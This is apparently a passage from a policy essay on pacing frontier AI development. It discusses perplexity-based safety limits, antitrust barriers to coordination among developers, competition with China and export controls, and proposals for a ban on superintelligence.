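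Perplexity's most damaging omission, for a safety limit, is later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although nearly three years of progress separated them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that progress, and developers could respond to such a limit by putting their effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI does propose using other evaluations alongside it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks perplexity is a natural measure to track and to base limits on, and one of her colleagues prefers it to limits on computing power because much recent progress has come from using computers more efficiently. Perplexity would work better as an early warning that a model needs new tests than as the limit itself.

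Nobody has set a limit yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the later essay doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. It identifies the main difference between the companies as who would set the limits, since OpenAI would leave them to an agreement between developers and Amodei would put them in law.

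### Rivals, antitrust and China

OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. While Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing down, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Restraint by Anthropic and OpenAI still reduces the risk from those two companies, but may also shift customers and influence to other developers.

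An agreement among all of them could solve this problem, but it could also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay their best products could look like one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, rejecting its argument that price competition would make buildings less safe. There is also good reason to be suspicious of agreements among rivals. In 1969 the American government accused the largest carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting the charge.

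Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Courts are more tolerant of open technical standards than of agreements to limit output, so the companies would probably take less legal risk by agreeing on how to measure perplexity than by agreeing on a score at which to stop. A developer can also publish its own scores without any agreement. A limit set by Congress would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with rivals. This strongly favors Amodei's route over OpenAI's, unless Congress or the antitrust authorities first give the companies permission to coordinate.

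Opponents suspect that such a law would mainly protect the companies that asked for it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says the largest developers would write the rules and keep competitors out. He adds that Amodei worries a great deal about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic has supported apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. According to Hot Air, however, sample legislation from Anthropic counts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. Today's leading models use about 10²⁷, so the threshold would cover models trained with a hundredth of their computing power. It is also lower than the 10²⁶ in the Californian and New York laws. Legislators could fix this by raising the threshold, and Anthropic would lose little by suggesting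 it.

The objection about China is harder to answer. Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would bind only American developers, while Chinese developers have published new flagship models almost every month this year. In September, 33 Chinese researchers posted a road map towards AI that improves its own successors. China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's first essay by criticising "fearmongering", and a state newspaper called the essay a Cold War playbook.

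Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. The National reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. He would also block China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights better and crack down on distillation. He puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would be a sixth to a half of that, although the table above suggests that progress would slow by less than the full wait. Repeated waits could use up the lead unless the export controls worked or China agreed to similar limits. Chinese developers would also slow down if they depend on copying American models, but it would be unsafe to rely on that.

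### The case for a ban

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in force. Sanders argues that easing off the accelerator is not enough when you are driving towards a cliff.

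Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI says nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The waiting-period arithmetic supports his claim, unless an agency often blocked models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doubt that an agency could use this power well. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so judging models case by case would let companies proceed dangerously with official approval.

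Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with much of Amodei's new essay but distrusts Anthropic. He says the only federal bill the company has supported is its own October draft, which attempted none of the sensible measures in the essay. Amodei has promised to make passing all five principles into law one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill the essay describes to test whether Anthropic will support it.

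Amodei rejects a pause or ban as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has not explained why he believes it or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would, they disagree about whether China would take part and how anyone could check, but if he would not, his objection to a pause does not really depend on China.

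A ban would also require a definition of superintelligence precise enough for a court and a way to recognise a model that was about to cross the line, which would mainly mean using the tests that Westover and Sheffield distrust. Drawing the line well below the danger could reduce the ban's dependence on such tests, but it would also forbid some harmless and useful models. A ban would not by itself stop developers abroad. But a pause has one practical advantage over case-by-case approval, because an inspector can more easily check that a data centre has stopped a large training run than judge the model it would have produced.

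Congress may take up these proposals soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want a bill. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Anthropic will probably have to decide before any such law exists whether to begin pretraining in January.
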